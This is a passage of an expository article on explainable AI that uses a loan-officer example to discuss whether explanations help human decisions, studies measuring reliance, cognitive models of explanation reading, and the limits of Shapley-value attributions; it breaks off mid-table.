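# Explanations Fitted to Human Reasoning, and Whether Seeing a Model's Reasoning Helps People Work with AI

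## What an explanation is meant to do for the person using an AI system

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field of research that develops ways to show people why an AI model produced a particular output. Modern models learn from data, and even their builders cannot find the reason for a single answer by reading the millions or billions of numbers inside them. Researchers have therefore designed displays to accompany the answer. Some score each piece of input data, some colour an image, some give reasons in words, and the newest show the text a language model writes before giving its answer.

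In most experiments on AI explanations, a model gives advice, a person makes the decision, and an explanation appears beside the advice on the screen. For example, a loan officer might be considering an applicant who wants to borrow €15,000. She earns €2,400 a month, already owes €9,000 and missed two payments last year, and the model recommends refusal. The model is right more often than not, but the officer doesn't know which of its recommendations are wrong. The explanation is meant to help the officer identify them.

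Consumer groups such as BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), want people to be able to learn whether and how an AI system affected a decision about them. Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to such an explanation from anyone who uses a high-risk system, including one for credit scoring, to make a decision that seriously affects them. The article has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but the European Commission's *AI Omnibus* (2025) explains that it has no practical effect while no system legally counts as high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify credit scoring and similar uses as high-risk.

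That right belongs to the applicant, but the officer needs an explanation that gives reasons to follow or overrule this piece of advice.

### The kinds of explanation

| Kind | What it shows | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | A score for each input, saying how much it pushed the model towards its output | Missed payments: +0.31 towards refusal. Income: −0.12 |
| Heat map (also saliency map) | A feature attribution for an image, drawn as colour over the picture | On the scanned bank statement, the overdraft line is dark red |
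| Example-based explanation | Earlier cases that resemble this one | Two past applicants with similar debts and income, both of whom defaulted |
| Counterfactual explanation | What would have to change in the input for the model to give another output | "With debts below €6,000, the recommendation would have been approval" |
| Written rationale | A text arguing for an answer, usually produced after the answer | "Her recent missed payments suggest that another loan would overstretch her" |
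| Chain of thought, or reasoning trace | The intermediate text a language model writes before its final answer | "Income 2,400, rent 900, existing repayments 350. The new loan adds 310, which leaves 840. Two missed payments. Refuse" |
| Reasoning summary | A shortened rewriting of the trace, which users see in its place | "Weighed income against debts and payment history" |

The simplest way to compute a feature attribution is to delete or alter one input at a time and measure how much the output changes. Shapley values, the best-known refinement, average each input's contribution over many combinations of the other inputs. Researchers also apply heat maps to text by shading the words with the highest scores.

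Kinds of explanation differ in how much they leave the reader to work out. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), shows highlighted words, a written rationale and a chain of thought side by side for the same fact-checking case. The highlights might pick out "Rodney", "California" and "USA", but the reader has to notice that the name in the claim matches the name in the evidence. A written rationale can state that match outright.

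### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the model's output, and plausible if people find it convincing. It can have one property without the other. Suppose the bank's model has learned to mark down applicants from certain postcodes, and this applicant lives in one of them. A written rationale that cites her missed payments would convince most loan officers but misstate how the model reached its output. A table of 200 exact attribution scores might be faithful but of no use to a loan officer. Sun treats usefulness as a third, separate property. An explanation is useful if it helps people reach their goal, such as making a more accurate decision.

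If an explanation is to help the officer by way of understanding the model, four things have to hold.

1. The display is faithful.
2. The officer can read it, and draws the right conclusion about the model from it.
3. Reading it improves the officer's discrimination of advice, so that the officer accepts more of the right recommendations, or fewer of the wrong ones, without an equal loss on the other side.
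4. The gain is worth the effort. If each explanation takes three minutes to study, 100 applications cost five more hours of work.

An explanation doesn't help if any step fails. A loan officer may understand that an applicant's debts led to the recommendation and still not know whether they should have led to it.

It is less obvious than it looks that explanations should help at all. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, begin with an ideal decision-maker, who sees all the data that the model received, sees the advice, and knows how often each combination of the two goes with each outcome. A program computes the explanation from that same data and advice, so it cannot contain any information about the loan that they lacked. Write X for the data, Ŷ for the advice, Z for the explanation and R for the best payoff that anyone could expect from a given set of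 information. Then

R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ),

and the ideal decision-maker gains nothing. Real officers can gain, because they do not extract everything that is in the file. Guo and colleagues accordingly value an explanation by the improvement it brings: the average payoff of people who have it, minus the average payoff of people who have the same data and advice without it.

They also hold that faithfulness is neither necessary nor sufficient for an explanation to improve human understanding. The chain above shows why it is not sufficient. One of their reanalyses shows how a display can raise people's scores without being faithful, which suggests that faithfulness is not necessary. The data came from Lai and Tan (2018), *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Heat maps of the words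 that mattered most to the model raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points. Heat maps that shaded words at random raised it by 7, and the margins of error overlap.

Random shading carries no information about the model. It most likely raised people's scores by making the advice look better founded. The model was right on 87% of the reviews, while people on their own do no better than chance, so almost anything that led people to follow the model more often would have raised their scores. Lai and Tan found that adding an explanation to the model's answer improved accuracy about as much as stating that the model performed well, so a bank that wanted only this effect could show the model's success rate instead of an explanation.

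An explanation can also have a legitimate use without being faithful to the model. A rationale that misdescribes the model may still point the officer to a missed payment they had overlooked, which teaches them something about the applicant but nothing about the model.

### Measuring whether an explanation helps

The natural way to test an explanation is to compare people who see the AI's advice with an explanation to people who see only the advice, a condition called AI-only support. Comparing the first group to people who have no AI combines the effect of the explanation with the effect of the advice, which is often much larger.

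Overreliance means accepting the AI's advice when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Discrimination of advice combines the two by subtracting the share of wrong advice a person accepts from the share of right advice they accept. Someone who accepts everything scores zero, and so, on average, does someone who decides by tossing a coin. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) formally makes the same distinction between how often people follow the AI and how well they tell one case from another.

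Experiments measure reliance in different ways. If an officer has already decided to refuse before seeing the model recommend refusal, their agreement doesn't show that they relied on it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore has people answer first and looks only at cases where the AI then disagrees, counting overreliance when someone switches from a right answer to a wrong one. Other experiments count every acceptance of wrong advice, including errors the person would have made alone, so their rates of overreliance can't be compared with those from the stricter measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of these measures, describes the research as fragmented.

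Two further measures concern the person's knowledge. Forward simulation tests a person's understanding of the model by having them predict its output for a given input. For example, the officer reads a new application and guesses what the model will recommend. Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. An officer who feels 80% sure of each of 100 decisions and gets 80 right is well calibrated.

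*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes two standards for how well a person and an AI perform together. Augmentation means that the person does better with the AI than alone. Synergy means that the two together do better than either alone. Augmentation may be all that matters where the law or ethics requires a human decision. But if a bank could let the model decide by itself, accuracy is a reason to keep a loan officer involved only if there is synergy.

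### A worked example with 100 decisions

Suppose the officer decides 100 applications, each a yes or a no, and the AI is right on 80 of them. Since there are only two answers, rejecting wrong advice gives the right one. If p is the share of cases on which the AI is right, a the share of right advice that the officer accepts, and w the share of wrong advice that the officer accepts, the officer's score is

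100 × [p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − w)].

With no explanation, the officer accepts 85% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice. The officer therefore makes 76 right decisions, by accepting 68 of the 80 good recommendations and rejecting 8 of the 20 bad ones. The table adds two invented explanations, a persuasive one that makes all advice more convincing and an informative one that exposes errors. Its last column repeats the calculation for an AI that is right in only 50 cases.

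| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Discrimination (points) | Score, AI right on 80 | Score, AI right on 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 85% | 60% | 25 | 76 | 62.5 |
| Persuasive explanation | 95% | 90% | 5 | 78 | 52.5 |
| Informative explanation | 90% | 30% | 60 | 86 | 80 |

With the better AI, the persuasive explanation leads to two more right decisions, even though the officer has almost stopped telling good advice from bad. With the weaker AI, the same change in behaviour leads to ten fewer. The informative explanation increases right decisions with either AI. The persuasive explanation raises acceptance of right advice by 10 points and of wrong advice by 30, so it helps only if the AI is right more than three times as often as it is wrong, or on more than 75% of cases. An experimenter who tested it with an accurate model and reported only the number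 of right decisions would recommend it, but a bank that used it with a worse model would make more wrong decisions.

How often people follow the AI overall is also a poor guide to how well they decide. With the 80% AI, the officer without an explanation accepts 80 recommendations and the officer with the informative explanation accepts 78, yet their scores differ by ten. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) explains why. If an AI is right on two thirds of cases and people follow it on two thirds, their accuracy can be anything from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which third of its recommendations they reject.

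Suppose the officer alone would get 65 right. With the 80% AI, all three conditions achieve augmentation, but only the informative explanation achieves synergy, because the other two scores, 76 and 78, are below what the model scores alone. With the 50% AI and no explanation, the officer does slightly worse than alone.

Experiments have found both patterns. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), feature-based explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right, but less accurate than they were with no AI when it was wrong. Example-based explanations also helped when the AI was right, and they didn't reduce people's accuracy when it was wrong.

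The same kind of explanation may help people correct an AI's errors on one task and hinder them on another. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave people ten logic questions from the American law school admission test, with an AI that was right on six. People who saw only the AI's answers agreed with 62.5% of the right ones and corrected 27.5% of the wrong ones. With rationales written by a language model, those figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%, and overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%, above the AI's own 60%. On visual pattern puzzles, people with language-model rationales corrected only 16.2% of the AI's errors. This was the lowest rate of any group that received advice, although the differences between those groups could be due to chance. Each group had 20 people. The rationales also came from different models, Claude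 3.7 Sonnet for the puzzles and ChatGPT-5 for the logic questions, so the task may not fully explain the different results.

### Why ratings of trust or liking do not measure help

Asking people for their opinions is easier than any of this. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 100 user studies, cites an earlier review in which the questionnaires dealt mainly with transparency, usefulness, usability, satisfaction and trust. Trust is a flawed measure because more of it is good only when the advice is right, and people would presumably give the persuasive explanation in the example excellent ratings.

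In another experiment, with 27 people and the same type of visual puzzle, Cohen and colleagues found that explanations made people more confident but no more accurate. Each person answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could revise at each step. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after people saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence, on a five-point scale, barely changed with the answer (3.66 to 3.61) and rose to 3.81 with the explanation. On the logic questions, the rationales that helped most also got the best ratings, but nobody could have told from the ratings alone whether explanations were helping people answer correctly.

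Forward simulation, in which people predict the AI's output, looks like a sounder substitute because it has right and wrong answers, but in one study its results did not match those from decision-making. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, used photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged, with 75% accuracy, whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. One explanation showed four similar plates whose fat content the AI knew, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. People who had to predict the AI's verdict trusted and preferred the similar plates. Other participants, who judged the meals themselves with the AI's help, trusted and preferred the ingredient lists, yet they were better at spotting the AI's errors with the similar plates. Buçinca and colleagues attribute the mismatch to attention,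 since predicting the AI's verdict requires people to study the explanation, while people making a decision can just glance at the advice.

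## Designing explanations from how people reason

Most explanation methods come from people who build models, who have generally relied on their own sense of what a good explanation looks like. Tim Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, objected that XAI researchers rarely built on the work of philosophers and psychologists, who had long studied how people explain things. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveyed more than 250 social science publications and drew lessons from them for designers. A journal published the review in 2019. That year, Brian Lim and colleagues in Singapore published a design framework that draws on it, and Lim's group has since written programs that imitate a person reading an explanation.

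### How people explain things to one another

People's explanations are contrastive. Someone who asks why P happened usually expected something else, Q, which Miller calls the foil, and wants to know why P happened instead. In Miller's running example, a program sorts pictures of spiders and insects, and a user asks why it labelled one picture a spider instead of a beetle. The program answers that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. It doesn't need to mention stingers, because neither animal has one, but stingers would matter if the user asked why the picture wasn't labelled a bee.

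The foil matters in the loan case too. The applicant's missed payments may explain why the model refused her instead of approving her. But they would count against a loan of any size, so they don't explain why it refused €15,000 instead of offering €5,000. *Explainable AI* (2017), a paper by Miller and co-authors, notes that questions with a foil are often easier to answer than requests for all the causes, because the explainer only needs to know how the two cases differ.

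People also select which causes to mention when they explain something. A loan refusal has many causes, including interest rates, the bank's past losses and the applicant's whole working life, but an officer explaining it mentions only one or two. Miller therefore distinguishes explaining from listing causes, and a full table of attribution scores only lists them. People also find causes more satisfying than statistics, so they would still ask why after hearing that "most applicants like her default."

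Finally, explanations are social. They are part of a conversation, and the explainer fits them to what the listener seems to believe. The officer might say "affordability" to a colleague but would have to explain the sums to the applicant. Miller's imaginary user keeps asking questions, such as how the program knows that spiders have eight legs and why the animal isn't an octopus. To answer well, the program has to keep track of what it has already told the user.

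All this describes the explanations people offer and accept, which has more to do with how plausible an explanation is than how useful it is. People are also biased in what they choose to include. A program that copied them might mention the missed payments and leave out the postcode, which was the one thing the officer needed to know.

### The 2019 framework and the clinicians

*Designing Theory-Driven User-Centric Explainable AI* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2019) turns research on human reasoning into a design procedure. Its framework covers how people ought to reason, how they actually reason, how AI systems generate explanations, and how those explanations could correct people's errors. A designer identifies the user's goals and likely biases, then uses the framework's links to choose suitable explanation features. The biases come from research on medical decisions, where doctors under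 time pressure rely on quick pattern-matching.

| Bias | What goes wrong | Suggested feature |
|---|---|---|
| Representativeness | The case resembles a familiar condition, and the doctor doesn't check whether another fits better | Typical patients for each diagnosis, with the differences marked |
| Availability | Memorable conditions seem more common than they are | The base rate of each diagnosis |
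| Anchoring | The doctor settles on an early idea | Attributions for several diagnoses, and counterfactuals that would overturn the leading one |
| Confirmation | The doctor looks only for support | The patient's findings first and the AI's diagnosis afterwards |

To try out the framework, Wang and colleagues built a dashboard for diagnosing intensive-care patients. Its model used 833 features computed from 17 vital signs. Fourteen hospital clinicians, aged 24 to 29, each spent about half an hour with the dashboard, thinking aloud as they diagnosed one or two real cases.

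Most of the clinicians did not want to see the AI's diagnosis first because they feared it would sway them. One clinician saw the system get the first case right, started the second case from its predictions, and reached a wrong diagnosis. The others typically formed their own hypothesis and then used the AI to look for alternatives, paying most attention to predictions or attributions they hadn't expected.

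The sessions also revealed problems the theory had not predicted. The attribution chart showed one of the systolic and diastolic blood pressure readings counting toward a heart attack and the other against it, which one clinician found contradictory because the two readings are related. Clinicians distrusted a single score for how similar two patients were and preferred to compare the patients' vital signs. They wanted base rates for similar patients instead of for everybody. They also asked for examination notes and heart traces, which the model did not use.

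Wang and colleagues concluded that a system should show the patient's data and attributions before its diagnosis, although designers usually recommend the reverse order to avoid overloading people. The sessions are good evidence of what young hospital doctors ask for. But they had no comparison group and did not measure diagnostic accuracy, so they can't show that any feature in the table reduces the bias listed beside it.

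### What people do with feature scores

Lim's group later reversed the procedure in *CoAX* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026). They first watched how people used common displays, then wrote a program to do the same. In the task, called forward simulation, participants saw five attributes of a wine, such as its alcohol and acidity, and predicted whether the AI would call it "Type 1" or "Type 2". The labels stood for low and high quality, but the researchers hid this to avoid negative connotations.

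Twenty students thought aloud through two sessions of ten trials. In sessions with an explanation, they predicted the AI's answer before seeing the explanation, predicted again with it, and then saw the right answer. Some sessions used signed attributions, shown as coloured bars pointing towards one type or the other. Others used unsigned importance scores, which Rawshan and colleagues made by setting every negative attribution to zero. The scores showed how strongly an attribute had supported the AI's answer, but not what the answer was.

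| Display | Strategy | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | Sensitive features | Settles on a few attributes that seem to matter in general and recalls wines with similar values |
| Importance scores | Salient features | Takes the attributes with the highest scores for this wine and recalls wines with similar values on those |
| Importance scores | Attribution sum | Remembers which type each attribute points to, then adds up the scores on each side |
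| Importance scores | Importance categorisation | Looks for patterns in the scores and ignores the wine's actual values |
| Signed attributions | Attribution sum | Adds up the bars on each side |

Everyone who saw signed attributions ended up adding the bars, at least roughly. People who saw importance scores fell into three groups, and a few got confused, ignored the scores and went back to the strategy they would have used with no explanation.

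### A model of the person's memory

CoAX, short for Cognitive-Oriented Attribution eXplanation, is a computer model of these strategies. It rests on instance-based learning, a theory in which people decide by recalling similar past cases. Write x for the new wine and x′ for one the person has seen before. The remembered wine gets the weight

S(x, x′) = e^(−α·d(x, x′) + A), where A = −λ ln Δt.

Here d is the distance between the two wines on the attributes the person attends to, and α is how sharply weight falls with distance. A, the activation, fades with Δt, the time since the person saw the wine. Rawshan and colleagues set the decay rate λ at 0.5, a value from earlier memory research, so a memory four times as old has half the weight. If A falls below a retrieval threshold ρ, the person can't recall the wine. The probability of answering "Type 2" is the total weight of the remembered Type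 2 wines divided by the total weight of all remembered wines.

In this example, a person uses the salient-features strategy with the average values fitted for it, α = 28.6 and ρ = −2.62. The display gives alcohol and sulphates the highest scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, the new wine has an alcohol value of 0.8 and a sulphates value of 0.7. The distance between the new wine and each past wine is the average squared difference on those two attributes. The three past wines are invented.

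| Past wine | Alcohol | Sulphates | AI's answer | Δt | d | A | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.9 | 0.6 | Type 2 | 100 | 0.01 | −2.30 | 0.075 |
| Green | 0.6 | 0.7 | Type 1 | 25 | 0.02 | −1.61 | 0.113 |
| Blue | 0.8 | 0.7 | Type 2 | 400 | 0 | −3.00 | Forgotten |

The probability of "Type 2" is 0.075 / (0.075 + 0.113), or 40%, so this person will more likely say "Type 1". Blue matches the new wine exactly, but the person saw it too long ago for it to count. If the person had a better memory, Blue would add a weight of 0.05, and the probability would rise to 53%.

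The attribution-sum strategy has a different formula,

P(Type 2) = σ(ζ × Σ aᵣyᵣ),

where aᵣ is the size of attribute r's score, yᵣ is +1 if it points to Type 2 and −1 if it points to Type 1, and σ converts any number into a probability. The sensitivity ζ averaged 2.83. Suppose alcohol scores 0.4 and sulphates 0.1 towards Type 2, and acidity scores 0.2 towards Type 1. With signed bars the sum is 0.3, and the person answers "Type 2" with a probability of 70%. With importance scores the acidity bar disappears, and the person has to remember which way the other two point. Someone who gets alcohol the wrong way round arrives at −0.3, and the probability falls to 30%.

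### How well people and the model did

For the main study, Rawshan and colleagues recruited 335 people online and assigned each person one display and one of three datasets. The results leave out another 165 people, a third of those who tried, who had failed questions that checked whether they could read the screen. In each session, participants completed ten training trials, then predicted the AI's answers both with and without the explanation.

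| Display in training | On screen in the test? | Income | Forest type | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed attributions | Yes | 85.8% | 94.7% | 83.8% |
| Importance scores | Yes | 80.1% | 61.7% | 65.4% |
| Signed attributions | No | 79.7% | 56.6% | 66.7% |
| Importance scores | No | 73.7% | 58.6% | 69.1% |
| No explanation | No | 68.4% | 58.0% | 61.3% |

Signed attributions do very well in the first row, but people can get the model's answer by summing the bars, because the scores add up, at least approximately, to the model's output. On the forest data, people matched the AI 95% of the time with the bars and 57% without them, no better than people who had never seen an explanation. Rawshan and colleagues report that training with explanations left people with lasting knowledge of the model, but their tests support this in only one of six comparisons, for importance scores on the wine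 data.

The model of memory fitted individual choices fairly well. Its fit scores, converted into probabilities, show that it gave the answers people chose a typical probability of 73% in the signed-attribution group, compared with 65% for the best of three ordinary machine-learning models. The figures were 68% and 55% with importance scores, and 63% and 56% with no explanation. Across groups, the accuracy of simulated people had a correlation of 0.99 with that of real people.

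This result is weaker because Rawshan and colleagues scored the model on the same decisions they fitted it to, and matching those is easier than predicting new ones. Also, on a second measure, which penalises a model for each adjustable parameter, CoAX kept only a small lead in two groups and lost to a small neural network in the signed-attribution group, by 25.7 to 21.3 (lower is better).

Rawshan and colleagues also used the fitted model to infer who had used which strategy. When importance scores were shown, 37–39% of sessions fitted the attribution sum, the most accurate strategy. Another 22–35% fitted the sensitive-features strategy. Those people apparently ignored the explanation, and they did worst overall. Importance categorisation, which fitted 3–7% of sessions, fails because a high score for alcohol can mean either that high alcohol pointed to one type or that low alcohol pointed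 to the other. The answers of 14.2% of participants looked most like random guessing. Many of the differences between the weaker strategies are small enough to be chance, but the advice to show which way each score points is sound, because people who have to work out the direction themselves often get it wrong or give up.

Simulating people can also help researchers decide what to test next. CoAX predicts that adding attributes makes the AI harder to anticipate when people see no explanation, but easier when they see signed attributions. Rawshan and colleagues treat such results as hypotheses to test with real users.

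They also chose datasets and lay participants to limit the influence of prior knowledge, which is much of what an expert brings to a task. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, start from that knowledge. In their model, people assume that the AI believes what they believe, then revise this assumption by comparing its explanation with the one they would have given. A loan officer who would have cited the missed payments, and sees that the AI's explanation cites them too, concludes that it thinks as they do. Yang and colleagues found that their model also predicted people's inferences quantitatively. It may be the better guide to professionals, who usually come to a case with opinions.

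### Rules or weights

Attributions describe one case at a time. *Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared two displays that summarise the whole model. One showed a weight for each attribute, so that people could multiply each value by its weight and add up the results. The other was a decision tree, with branching rules such as "if alcohol is above 11, go right". Participants had to predict the AI's answer and, in a second task, change one attribute to flip it.

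Interviews with 24 students revealed seven strategies. Some students predicted from weights by doing rough arithmetic, while others remembered only whether each attribute raised or lowered the sum. Students given a decision tree followed its branches. To change the prediction, students worked backwards from the sum, adjusted an influential attribute intuitively, moved a value across one of the tree's thresholds, or repeated a change they had made before.

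In the main study of 340 people, the better display depended on the data. The tree worked better for judging whether mushrooms were edible, where the attributes combine in less regular ways. People predicted the AI correctly 78.7% of the time with the tree in view and 65.6% with the weights. On wine quality, where the relationships are closer to straight lines, people who had learned the weights did better once the display was gone, at 72.3% compared with 63.9% for those who had learned the tree. The tree's rules were hard to remember, and hiding them lowered accuracy by 11 to 15 percentage points, while hiding the weights made no significant difference. Flipping the AI's answer was harder than predicting it. On the wine data, people succeeded in 43.6% of trials with the weights and 26.8% with the tree.

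To explain the pattern, Rawshan and colleagues built a second model, CoXAM, which adds a choice between strategies. Each strategy has the value

V = U − γT,

where U is the chance that it gives the right answer, T is the time it takes and γ is how much the person minds spending a second. Suppose reading the tree takes 9.1 seconds and weighing the attributes 11.1, as the model estimates for the wine data. A person will then accept slightly worse answers from the tree as long as the lost accuracy is less than 2γ. This is why simulated people who had learned both displays preferred the tree even where it was a little less accurate.

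CoXAM came within about 2 percentage points of human accuracy on the prediction task and 5.5 on the flipping task. According to CoXAM, people repeated an earlier change in about 43% of the flipping attempts with rules, which was the fastest but least accurate strategy. Another 300 people, nearly half of everyone who tried, had failed the screening questions, so even these simple displays with six attributes were too hard for many members of the public.

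### Matching the display to the task

Iris Vessey's *cognitive fit theory* (1991), which predates XAI, holds that no display is best for everything, because a display helps when its form matches the task. As *Adaptive cognitive fit* (2022) summarises it, people build a mental picture of the problem before they solve it. If the display's form doesn't match the task, they have to translate the information to build that picture, and the extra effort makes their decisions worse. For example, a table suits an officer who needs the exact size of a debt, and a line chart suits one who wants to know whether the debt is growing.

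The results for rules and weights are compatible with this but don't test it. Which display worked better depended on the data as well as the task, and nobody had predicted which one should fit. Without a prediction, it is easy to say afterward that whichever display worked better was the better fit.

In 2020 Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, in *COGAM*, estimated the mental load of reading a chart by counting its visual chunks. A curve has one more chunk than it has turning points, so a line that rises, falls and rises again has three. A designer can make this count before showing the chart to anyone. The researchers calibrated the count against reading times and used it to simplify explanations, smoothing some curves and replacing others with a single bar. In a study with 398 people and in simulations, they found that this could reduce the load without making the explanation a less accurate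 account of the model.

### From predicting the AI to deciding well

Cognitive fit theory also gives a reason for caution about both 2026 studies. They fitted explanations to the task of predicting the AI, but the officer's task is deciding on a loan. An officer who could predict all 100 of the model's recommendations would still not know which 20 were wrong. To identify those, the officer also needs knowledge about borrowers to compare with the model's reasoning.

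Rawshan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not built a version of CoXAM that simulates joint decisions. It would need one mental model of the AI, another of the truth, and some account of trust, they write. They also warn that designers who tune displays only to prediction scores may harm other goals. Results on the two tasks had already diverged in the experiment with photographs of meals.

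A more recent design fits explanations to how users make the decision, but its evaluation relies on users' opinions. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, interviewed ten people about how they spot fake reviews and instructed a language model to write explanations around the cues they mentioned, such as first-hand detail and believable emotion. In a test with 166 people, these explanations had advantages over highlighted words in ratings of understandability, satisfaction, trust and persuasiveness. An explanation built from reasons users would give will seem plausible to them whether or not it is faithful to the classifier.

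In *See What I Mean?*, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether an AI was right. Their model, CUE (Cognitive Understanding of Explanations), divides understanding into three steps, each of which depends on a property of the display. Perceiving the display requires legibility, which pale yellow on white lacks. Comprehending it requires readability, which a decision tree with more than 20 branches lacks. Interpreting it requires interpretability, which a sentence such as "Model output reflects input patterns" lacks.

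To test the model, Labarta and colleagues showed 455 people heat maps in three colour schemes and asked each person to judge 16 image classifications. Participants were right 51.4% of the time and distinguished good advice from bad by less than 3 points, yet their average confidence was 73%. The colour scheme made no difference to accuracy. Participants with impaired vision reported more effort and less confidence, and a colour scheme designed for colour-blind readers did not eliminate these differences.

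Labarta and colleagues see this as support for CUE, because changing the legibility affected how hard the task felt. But people who are already guessing can hardly do worse, so the experiment could not test whether an illegible heat map also worsens judgements.

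## What Shapley values and heat maps can and cannot show

People can read a display correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. A high Shapley value for missed payments doesn't necessarily mean that the model would have decided differently without them, but a loan officer who sees it will probably assume so.

### How to compute a Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed Shapley values in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. In XAI, the inputs are the members and the model's output is the winnings. The calculation starts from a baseline, such as an average application, and switches the inputs one at a time to the applicant's real values. An input's Shapley value is the change in output from switching it, averaged over every possible order.

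Write N for the set of n inputs, and v(S) for the model's output when the inputs in the set S have their real values and the rest have baseline values. The Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With 20 inputs there are over a million sets, so in practice programs estimate the values from a sample. The most popular program is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017.

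For example, two simple loan models might each use two yes/no inputs, whether the applicant has a steady job and whether they have a clean payment record. The strict model approves only if both are yes, and the lenient model approves if at least one is. The applicant in this example has both, the baseline applicant has neither, and an output of 1 means approval.

| | Strict model | Lenient model |
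|---|---|---|
| Output with neither | 0 | 0 |
| Output with the job only | 0 | 1 |
| Output with the clean record only | 0 | 1 |
| Output with both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of the job | ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = 0.5 | ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.5 |
| Shapley value of the clean record | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Decision if she loses the job | Refusal | Approval |

In the strict model, the input added last gets all the credit, while in the lenient model the input added first gets it. Each input comes first in half of the orders and last in the other half, so every score is 0.5. An officer who saw only the scores could not tell the models apart, even though the strict model would deny the loan if the applicant lost her job and the lenient model would still approve it.

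A score of zero can mislead too. Suppose a model approves an applicant only when exactly one of two inputs is yes. It refuses this applicant, and both inputs get a score of zero, although changing either one would turn the refusal into an approval. Few banks would want such a model, but people do take a zero to mean that an input has no effect. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, point to a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival result.

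### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that larger models have the same problem (PNAS, 2024). Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for a given case and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model just adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input gets the score it would have had on its own. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a method often used for heat maps.

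The theorem also requires that the input can take a range of values around its present one and that the baseline includes values outside that range. The family of possible models must be flexible enough to include functions built from straight pieces, a condition that neural networks of reasonable size meet. Yes/no inputs can't take a range of values, so the theorem doesn't cover the strict and lenient models, though they illustrate it.

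Suppose a user wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the chance of approval, and applies some rule to the attribution scores to find out. Let p be the lowest probability that the rule gives the right answer for any model in which the chance rises, and q the same for any model in which it falls. Then

p + q ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin gives p = q = 0.5, which also adds up to 1, and no rule based on the scores alone can guarantee a better result.

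The proof relies on changing the model far from the case in question. Suppose approval depends on income alone, the applicant earns €2,400 a month and the baseline is €1,000. Two models both give a 30% chance of approval at €1,000 and 50% at €2,400. In one, the chance rises steadily and continues to rise past €2,400. In the other, it peaks at 60% at €2,000 and is still falling at €2,400. A complete method must give income a score of +0.2 in both models, but a small pay rise would help the applicant in the first and could hurt her in the second. Bilodeau and colleagues show how to build a model that combines any behaviour near the case with any score.

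This result describes the worst case, and models trained on real data might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues also proved that, for one family of very simple curves, the score has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, changed single inputs by up to 10% of their range, and checked whether the scores had predicted the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the tests. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method beat chance by much on images.

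Several things remain possible. If the model is linear, the scores do give the right answer. For a small enough change, so does the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as an input moves. And anyone who can run the model can change the input and see what happens. For a single input, Bilodeau and colleagues give the probability that n random trials will detect an effect as

1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ,

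where ε is the smallest effect that matters, δ is how far the input may move, and L is a limit on how fast the output can change. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five trials find a real effect 92% of the time and never report a false one. The cost grows quickly when many inputs can change together. For ten pixels where an X-ray might have a watermark, it takes roughly 20,000 trials to pass 90%. But an officer who wants to know about income only needs to rerun the application a few times, and will learn more from that than from the SHAP score.

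Another option is to score inputs in groups. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scoring each input separately fails even for some very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs, and that scoring groups can succeed. In the strict loan model, a single score of 1 for the pair would show the officer that the job and the clean record count only together.

### Why attribution methods disagree

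Two methods can also give different scores for the same decision by the same model. Suppose a model multiplies an input a by the square of an input b, where both inputs are 1 and both baselines are 0.

| Method | Score for a | Score for b | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
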